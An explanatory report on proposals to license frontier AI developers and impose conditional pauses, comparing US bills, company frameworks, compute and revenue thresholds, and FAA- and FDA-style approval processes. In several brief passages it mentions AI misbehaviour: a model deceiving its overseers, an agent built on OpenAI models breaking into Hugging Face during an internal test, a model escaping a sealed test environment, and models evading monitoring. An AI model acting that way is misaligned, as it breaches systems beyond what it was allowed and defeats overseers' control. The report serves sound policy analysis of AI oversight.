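# Licensing and Conditional Pauses for Frontier AI Developers

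## What are licences and conditional pauses for AI developers?

A licence for frontier AI is official permission that a company must hold before it trains, uses or releases one of the most capable AI models of its time. A conditional pause is a halt to such work that begins when a stated event occurs or safety evidence is missing, and ends once the developer meets stated requirements. Most software is subject to neither. A company can sell it without asking anyone, and answers to a court or a regulator afterwards if the software does harm. Other industries do normally require permission in advance, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as examples.

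### Frontier models and the harms in question

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. The definition includes "could" because many of the rules have to apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. Legislators therefore tend to use something they can measure early, usually the amount of computing used in training. A common compute threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

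A developer starts work on a model by buying or renting thousands of specialised chips in a data centre (Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). The model begins as a network of random numbers with no abilities. Training adjusts those numbers by repeatedly exposing the network to huge amounts of data, until the program can write software or solve mathematics problems. Staff then test the model and use it inside the company, including for AI research. The developer may then release it to customers. It can offer access through a website or a paid connection, which it can later close, or publish the whole model for download, after which nobody can recall it.

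These steps overlap, and a model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The proposals aim at a fairly narrow band of harms:

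- a person without expert training uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon;
- a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems on a scale that causes catastrophic damage;
- developers lose control of a model, for example because it deceives the people who are supposed to oversee it.

Legislators often define "catastrophic" numerically, such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Bias, privacy and unemployment are mostly matters for other laws.

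Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons not to wait and punish the developer after harm occurs, as happens with other products. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways round them. Models also spread through theft, imitation or publication, and fining the developer does not recover a stolen model.

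### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears this burden, so the court acquits the accused if the evidence leaves doubt. The manufacturer bears it for a new medicine, which regulators keep off the market if they have doubts.

The second half of that rule is important for AI because tests of a model are often inconclusive. Smith described the science of AI evaluation in 2024 as still in its infancy, and noted that even leading developers discovered safety problems after release. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of a current US bill, wants to put the burden on the companies, saying they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,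 2026).

### A scale of strictness

Larkfield, an invented developer, has just trained a model more capable than anything it has sold before and wants to release it next month. Its staff have tested whether the model would help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Some testers got useful help and others got none, and the staff disagree about what the results mean.

The table shows Larkfield's position under seven kinds of rule, from mildest to strictest. "Does nothing" means Larkfield takes no steps to satisfy the authorities.

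| Mechanism | If Larkfield does nothing | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The government can fine it for publishing nothing, but the model may go on sale. | Larkfield publishes the unclear result and releases the model. |
| Compulsory testing | It faces a penalty if it releases an untested model. | Larkfield has taken the test, which is all the rule demands, and may release. |
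| Outside audit | It faces a penalty for having no audit. | The auditor reports the doubt. Larkfield still decides. |
| Stop order | The release goes ahead until an authority steps in. | The model stays on sale unless the authority can establish the danger that the law describes. |
| Licence | The model stays unreleased. Releasing it is an offence. | The model stays unreleased until Larkfield has better evidence. |
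| General moratorium | Larkfield must stop anyway, like every other developer the rule covers. | No effect. The halt does not depend on Larkfield's own results. |
| Ban | Larkfield may never build or release a model of the forbidden kind. | No effect, unless the doubt is about whether the model is of that kind. |

The important difference is between the stop-order and licence rows. With the same inconclusive test results, Larkfield can release its model under a stop-order law but not under a licensing law.

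American proposals include examples of most of these rules. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of March 2026 would require the largest developers to publish certain information about how they train their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that centred on compulsory testing. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to join a federal evaluation programme, and would pay $1 million for each day they deployed a model without taking part, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

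So far, AI developers have mostly promised outside audits rather than undergone them. Six companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that hired no auditor would break its commitment without breaking the law.

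The clearest example of a stop-order power is in the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would risk penalties of up to $20 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the interest in such powers.

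In practice, these categories overlap. A stop-order law comes close to licensing if the authority can order a stop solely because evidence is missing, without showing any danger. A licensing law is weaker than it looks if applications are approved automatically when officials don't answer within a few weeks. The scale also ranks laws by their legal default, which is a poor guide to how much a decision will hurt a developer. An order to withdraw a product that millions of people already use may hurt Larkfield far more than a refusal to let it launch a new one.

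### What exactly needs the licence?

People who argue about "licensing AI" often mean different things by it. A licence can apply to a company, a training run, a release, or an outside auditor.

**The company.** Larkfield needs permission to be in the business. With it, the company may develop several models, but if it loses that permission, all of that work must stop. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act takes this approach, modelled on bank charters. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority, and both would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Individual high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

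Larkfield applies for permission before the training run starts. It cannot yet show what the model will do, so the authority reviews its security against theft, its risk assessments and its plans for handling incidents. This kind of permission is rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

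If the licence covers **release**, Larkfield trains freely and applies once it has a finished model. The usual comparison is drug approval. There is more evidence to judge at this point, but thieves may already have taken the model, and Larkfield's own staff may have used it for months. Whether that internal use needs permission depends on how the law defines the licensed act. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), so a developer's use of its own model would not count as deployment.

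The government can license **the auditors** that inspect Larkfield, known as independent verifiers, without requiring Larkfield itself to hold a licence. A verifier that does poor work can lose its permission to inspect. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the verifiers, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Headlines about "licensing" under the bill can therefore mislead readers into thinking that developers would need a licence.

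A government can combine these. Smith describes a system in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train there and another to offer the resulting models to customers. Smith also describes a cheaper variant with a single licence at release, which the authority would grant only if the developer could show that it had trained the model safely and securely. The weakness of this variant is that the authority might refuse a developer with poor security only after its model had been stolen.

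### Conditional pauses, fixed pauses and bans

A developer that needs a licence can't proceed until there is enough evidence to grant it permission, whereas a conditional pause usually lets the developer work until a specified event occurs. For example, Larkfield might have to stop if its model breaks out of a sealed computer environment during a test. It may resume when it has found the cause and shown that the repair holds, which could take anywhere from a week to years, depending on Larkfield and the difficulty of the problem.

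A fixed-length pause allows time for testing, but work may resume when the pause ends, whatever the tests have or haven't shown. For example, a legislative outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026 includes the idea of a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

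A permanent ban can be lifted only by a new law, if at all. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

The wording of the conditions can turn one of these measures into another. For Larkfield, a conditional pause is effectively a ban if nobody knows how to meet the requirements for lifting it, and a short delay if any well-presented report would meet them.

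### From 2023 to December 2026

Licensing became a mainstream proposal in the United States on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* recounts that Altman called for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. The request was unusual for the head of a technology company, and the senators received it warmly.

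The paper by Anderljung and colleagues supplied much of the detail that year. Its contributors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were more cautious than Altman. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other forms of regulation looked inadequate, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk warranted. In a short summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now".

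Blumenthal and Hawley went further in September 2023. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, companies would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The scheme also covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses, so it was broader than most later frontier bills.

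The industry's enthusiasm did not last. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 he shifted again, publicly agreeing with Amodei's call for slower development.

In early December 2026 the United States still had no licensing statute for frontier models, although *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's unpublished review of new models as a de facto licensing system. WLRN reported that President Trump had called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he had encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The November elections had given Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US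 Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three proposals under discussion would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only true licensing bill and would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government testers inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered the Act's biggest problem. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

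## Which developers and models would need permission?

A law that requires permission has to define who needs it. If the definition is too narrow, a dangerous model can go on sale without review, and if it is too broad, officials spend their time on harmless models and companies that pose no serious risk have to pay for compliance. Legislators can base the definition on the computing power used in training, the size or spending of the company, or what the model can do in tests.

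The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a June 2026 Anthropic policy document both use compute and company size to define which developers they cover. Neither would require every developer above its thresholds to hold a licence, but a licensing law could use the same definitions.

### Training compute

As introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. It also includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth as high.

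The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. The threshold also applies to companies of any size. But compute is only a proxy for danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examined the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. They found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above the threshold were particularly likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of the threshold had mostly intended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

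Training compute soon became a less reliable stand-in for capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, but this uses computing power after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. If earlier growth had continued, GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed about 10^27 operations, but it used less computing power in its main training run than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

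Anthropic provided stronger evidence on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company trains its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of them had advanced the frontier, in a statement covered in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

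*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from McCandlish that these totals include reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's broad method of counting would therefore not bring these models over the threshold. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov commented on that post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

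A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that 10^25 was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that such a low threshold could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The 10^27 figure may be right for the very largest models, but it is too high for most of the 2026 Claude models, for which Kaplan had the company's own records. It is hard to tell whether it is also too high for other developers' models, because developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons.

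A regulator would also have to decide which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations to train a model and another 3×10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The model is below a 10^26 threshold unless the regulator counts the operations used to generate the data, which bring the total to 1.1×10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem for training runs that crash and restart, for failed experiments, and for models that go on learning after release. Lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but developers would have an incentive to keep their totals just under the threshold, and regulators might have to audit training records to catch them.

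### The size of the company

The FRONTIER Act adds two tiers based on money. The duties in this table come from the bill's official *Section-by-Section Summary*. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report when releasing a frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
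| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an independent audit each year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verifier for continuing assessment |

The amounts are totals over the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates. A developer must pass both money tests to enter a tier, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would never count as large, however much it spent. The two upper tiers apply only to frontier developers, so a rich company that has never begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations is in neither.

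Under Anthropic's wording, the framework covers a developer that develops models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no AI revenue could therefore meet the financial condition through its spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would go further and base coverage mainly on the company. Their sample clause includes no compute figure and covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

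Their main argument is that rules about individual models would miss many of the risks, because those risks don't belong to any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold, and get a system as dangerous as one large model.

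Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its failure can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, since a manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, because developers keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. The comparison supports licensing the company rather than each release. Even so, they take no position on how strict the rules should be, and present their test as compatible with anything from disclosure to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants face.

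A company could try to escape a size rule by splitting its research budget among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have seen this tactic in banking and labour law, and can treat companies under common control as one. The FRONTIER Act does so by counting affiliates.

Small developers are harder to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier. They argue that the largest companies would still need rules of their own, but concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for regulating everyone else.

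The same objection applies to a small firm that finds a much more efficient training method, because it could build a dangerous model and stay below every spending threshold. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of its leading models, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). That is far below $1 billion, but it covers only training. A newcomer would also have to discover or copy the methods that made this possible.

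Legislators could lower the spending threshold to catch such a firm, but they would then regulate many harmless ones too. Sacks has already warned that a draft bill by Anthropic with a 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The June framework would protect start-ups more than that warning suggests, because a firm above 10^25 operations would have no duties under it until it also passed one of the financial tests.

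### Tested capabilities

A capability threshold would apply to any model with a specified capability, such as giving a beginner useful help with growing a dangerous virus. It would cover a dangerous model that a small firm trained with little compute, but not a large model that could do nothing dangerous. Anthropic's framework mentions a capability threshold as a possible later addition, in case the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

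A rule that applies to models found to have dangerous properties has trouble controlling training, because there must first be a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for such properties if finding one brought them under the law. Lawmakers could make testing compulsory, but they would then need some other threshold to decide who must test.

Capability tests may not be good enough to decide which models need permission. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Even a simple test can stop being useful as models improve. On MMLU, a well-known set of questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93%. A law that required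 permission only for models scoring above 95% would therefore cover almost none, however capable they became.

One way round this is to merge many tests into a single scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its *Capabilities Index*. Another is for developers to compare their models by a more basic measure, pretraining loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. Unlike a compute total, it would reflect gains from more efficient methods at that stage.

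The proposal has a serious weakness, however, because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored only 137 against o3's 149 on the version of Epoch's index that Anthropic uses internally. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. IT之家 reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

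Comparing companies is also difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers divide text into units differently and use different data, and that both affect the score. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model and direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring.

### Example: two developers

Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, used 8×10^25 operations to train its new model. It earned $6 billion last year, all from AI. It spent $4 billion on AI research that year and $11 billion over three years.

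Pinmoor, another invented company, is a start-up with a very efficient training method. Its model performs as well as Larkfield's but took only 2×10^25 operations to train. Pinmoor has earned $30 million and spent $150 million since it began.

| Rule | Larkfield | Pinmoor |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside. The model is below 10^26 operations. | Outside, for the same reason. |
| Anthropic's framework | Inside. It has eight times the compute and twelve times the revenue needed. | Outside. It passes the compute test but neither money test. |
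| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Inside, because of its research spending. | Outside. |
| Capability threshold | Depends on the test results. | Depends on the test results. |

Larkfield has enough revenue and spending for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but it isn't a frontier developer if it has never trained or started training a larger model. In that case it needs no verifier, and the Secretary of Commerce can't use the Act's emergency power to suspend the new model, because that power covers only frontier models. If Larkfield had trained a larger model before, it would be in the top tier, but the emergency power still wouldn't cover the new model. That would change if further reinforcement learning used more than another 2×10^25 operations, taking the model past the threshold for a frontier model.

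It is unclear whether the capability rule covers Larkfield, because the company's virus tests were inconclusive. Without a rule for inconclusive results, the company and the authority could disagree about whether the law applies.

### Changing the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies begin to cross it. This was perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's threshold, and the bill's drafters responded by covering only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

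The FRONTIER Act provides for only the first of these. The new Under Secretary of Commerce may "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. The section gives no power to lower a threshold, so lowering one would take an Act of Congress.

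The reasons for allowing increases are fairly clear from the factors the official must consider, which include better hardware, changing training costs and inflation. Each could extend the rules to companies that present no catastrophic risk. Allowing only increases also prevents the official from applying the rules to more companies without a vote in Congress, although the bill doesn't give this as a reason.

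The official must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and aim for thresholds that include the models presenting catastrophic risk. If models trained with 5×10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the official would be required to aim for a lower threshold but would have no power to set it. Kaplan's figures suggest that this could happen soon.

Anthropic's framework proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and doesn't limit changes to increases, though it calls for safeguards against giving officials too much discretion. In July 2025 the company suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). By June 2026 its revenue cutoff was five times as high, but its compute threshold was a tenth of the 10^26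 operations it had accepted as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

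## How would a licence application be decided?

Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier sections, now plans a successor to its model. The training run will take 3×10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold in most American proposals. The company does not currently need permission to start the run.

The most detailed plan for changing that is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. A hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, would make the decisions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further and drafted a complete statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, published as *Model Legislation* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the draft section by section in *RTFB* (2024). Neither plan has become law.

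### Permission to train

Under *Certified Safe*, Larkfield first tells the agency how much computing power it plans to use. If the figure is below 10^26, the process normally ends there. Officials could still review a model that falls slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design, which gives them some protection against the very efficient training methods described in the previous section.

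Larkfield's run is over the threshold, so the agency appoints a board of its own inspectors and independent machine-learning experts to make the decision at each gate up to release. Larkfield sends the board an application covering the model's design, the training data, a timetable, the planned safety measures and the security of each data centre. The company also has to predict how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. If its predictions are too high, it pays for safeguards the model doesn't need, and if they are too low, the board may later stop the run.

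*Certified Safe* sets no deadline for the board's decision. Training without the board's authorisation is illegal, so Larkfield has to wait until the board decides.

The Center for AI Policy's draft does set a deadline of 60 days for each application. Larkfield would need separate permits for its chips, the training run, possession of the finished model and its release. Three randomly chosen officials, called "AI judges", would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They could attach conditions or ask for changes. According to Mowshowitz, the draft allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet the deadline. Larkfield would still need its permit, so a late answer would presumably hold it up too.

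The judges would score each application against criteria that the agency would write later and update at least once a year. One factor is the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Mowshowitz took this to mean a company could follow every rule and still be refused a permit. He would have preferred more fixed requirements, so that a developer knows where it stands before it spends the money. But he accepted that developers can find ways round any purely technical rule, and that if officials were not allowed to use their judgement, the rules would have to be much stricter to give the same protection.

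Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could apply on a form of less than two pages.

A government could also introduce this gate gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with a duty to notify the government of large training runs. Later, the developer would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it would need approval before it could begin. Regulators already require this kind of approval for rocket launches. Belfield expects the extra burden to be small, because any company planning such an expensive run assesses the risks anyway. That is plausible for the early stages, when the developer only has to notify officials or send them an existing assessment. It is less plausible for the last stage, because waiting for approval could leave a very expensive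 data centre unable to do the work it was mainly meant for.

### Checks during training

Training takes months. At intervals, Larkfield saves and tests a copy of the unfinished model, known as a checkpoint. If the results fall outside the range Larkfield predicted, it has to revise its forecast for the rest of the run. If it forecasts a much more capable model, it needs stronger security and more safety measures.

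A licence to train can contain a conditional pause, which the board could order in extreme cases. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world only a third of the way through training. The board could also stop the run if it would probably have refused the licence had it seen the new forecast at the start.

The agency uses the same months to write the list of requirements that the model must meet before release, while Larkfield plans a test for each one. The FAA's lists for aircraft are very exact. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain stage of take-off, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds requirements for designs with unusual features, and it added 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* doesn't attempt a similar list for AI,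 and counts the difficulty of writing one among the most serious obstacles to the scheme.

Officials also need to know that Larkfield isn't training a second model in secret. Belfield describes a method where auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

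The Center for AI Policy's draft includes lighter checks for smaller models. A developer that uses at least 10^24 operations would register its plans and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several specified benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency, and would then need permits. This rule would cover Pinmoor, the efficient start-up that fell outside the FRONTIER Act in the previous section's example.

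### Use inside the company

Once training ends, Larkfield's engineers will want to use the model, perhaps to help build the next one. *Certified Safe* covers internal use in the final certificate rather than through a separate approval. The certificate lists the uses that the agency permits, and any other use is illegal, including use by the company's own staff. A developer that only wants to use a model internally could apply for a certificate limited to that, with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. Until it has a certificate, it may only test the model.

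The Center for AI Policy's draft reaches a similar result by requiring a permit to possess the model. According to Mowshowitz, using a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year.

This may be the hardest gate to enforce. A large training run needs thousands of chips and is difficult to hide, but an employee can copy a finished model without anyone outside the company noticing. *Certified Safe* relies heavily on whistleblowers here, and proposes legal protection and rewards for them. It compares the problem with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced pollution only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned of the devices in 2015, when an employee told them about it against his supervisors' instructions.

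### Permission to release

Larkfield now runs the agreed tests and submits a safety case, which argues, requirement by requirement, that the results are good enough. The next section covers what a safety case would have to contain. The agency has full access to the model. It repeats some of the tests, preferably without telling Larkfield which ones, and can add its own private tests. Larkfield can send in results as it gets them, so that officials don't have to read everything at the end.

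Suppose the virus tests are inconclusive again. The board can ask for more experiments. Larkfield can instead retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests about viruses, but would then have to repeat a large share of the other tests, because the change might have affected their results. Larkfield could also ask for a narrower certificate. If only approved hospitals and companies could use the model, the requirement might no longer apply. *Certified Safe* predicts that developers will prefer the narrower certificate because it doesn't require changing the model.

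Belfield's final stage works in much the same way. If independent tests don't show that a model is acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

### If nobody answers

Two Senate bills would give the developer much more freedom at this point. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the older one, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Under it, Larkfield would run an official test and send the results to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary could then open a review lasting at most 90 days, and could prohibit release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that had not been sufficiently mitigated.

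The bill forbids releasing a model only if the Under Secretary has prohibited it, so Larkfield could release its model if officials did nothing. The bill doesn't say that Larkfield must wait for the 90 days to pass, although the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation. After a prohibition, Larkfield could request a second review and appeal to the Secretary, and each could take another 90 days. The required tests could not cover loss of control over a model, because the bill limits them to the risks listed above.

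The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill from the first section, sets no pass mark. Larkfield would have to participate in the Department of Energy's programme and hand over whatever officials asked for, including the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). The Department would send Larkfield a report on the risks it found. If Larkfield had cooperated fully, it could then release the model even if the results were terrible. Officials might argue that "participation" includes waiting for the report, but the bill doesn't define the word or set a deadline for the report.

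The programme's real purpose is to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Center for AI Policy moved in a similar direction, describing its 2025 model legislation as establishing testing requirements.

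The table compares the four designs at the point of release.

| Design | Who decides | On what file | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A board at a new federal agency | Test results and arguments for each agreed requirement | None | No release |
| Center for AI Policy draft | Three judges at a new federal agency | An application, scored against the agency's criteria | 60 days | Probably no release |
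| Romney bill | An Under Secretary of Commerce, who may choose not to review | The developer's results on an official test | 90 days | The developer may release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody judges whether the model is safe enough | Whatever materials officials request | None | A developer that is taking part may release |

The United States has tried both defaults for approving new drugs. In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, which contained a poison used in antifreeze, killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. However, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside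 the United States, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and ended approval by default.

A company may normally begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects, but it needs explicit approval to sell the drug. Starting by default is reasonable for a trial with a limited number of patients under close medical supervision. A similar rule for AI would let a developer begin training if the regulator didn't respond, but not release the model. This would be harder to justify if a model can do serious damage before release.

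### Stolen and published models

Say Larkfield trains its model for four months and tests it for three. In the fifth month, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. Two months later the authority finds that the model is dangerous and refuses permission to release it. Larkfield obeys, but the intelligence service already has the model and can remove its safeguards.

*Certified Safe* argues for requiring approval before training, mainly because the authority can then check the data centre's security while there is still no model to steal. But the paper accepts that a government might begin by requiring approval only for release, and add the earlier requirement as models become more attractive to thieves.

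An earlier gate helps only if the authority can insist on good security. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, the fifth of which is meant to protect against the most capable states. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached even the third level, which would probably protect against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An authority that required the fifth level then would have had to refuse every applicant.

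A licence check at release comes early enough to stop a developer from publishing a model, but the authority has only one chance to do so, because revoking the licence later has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

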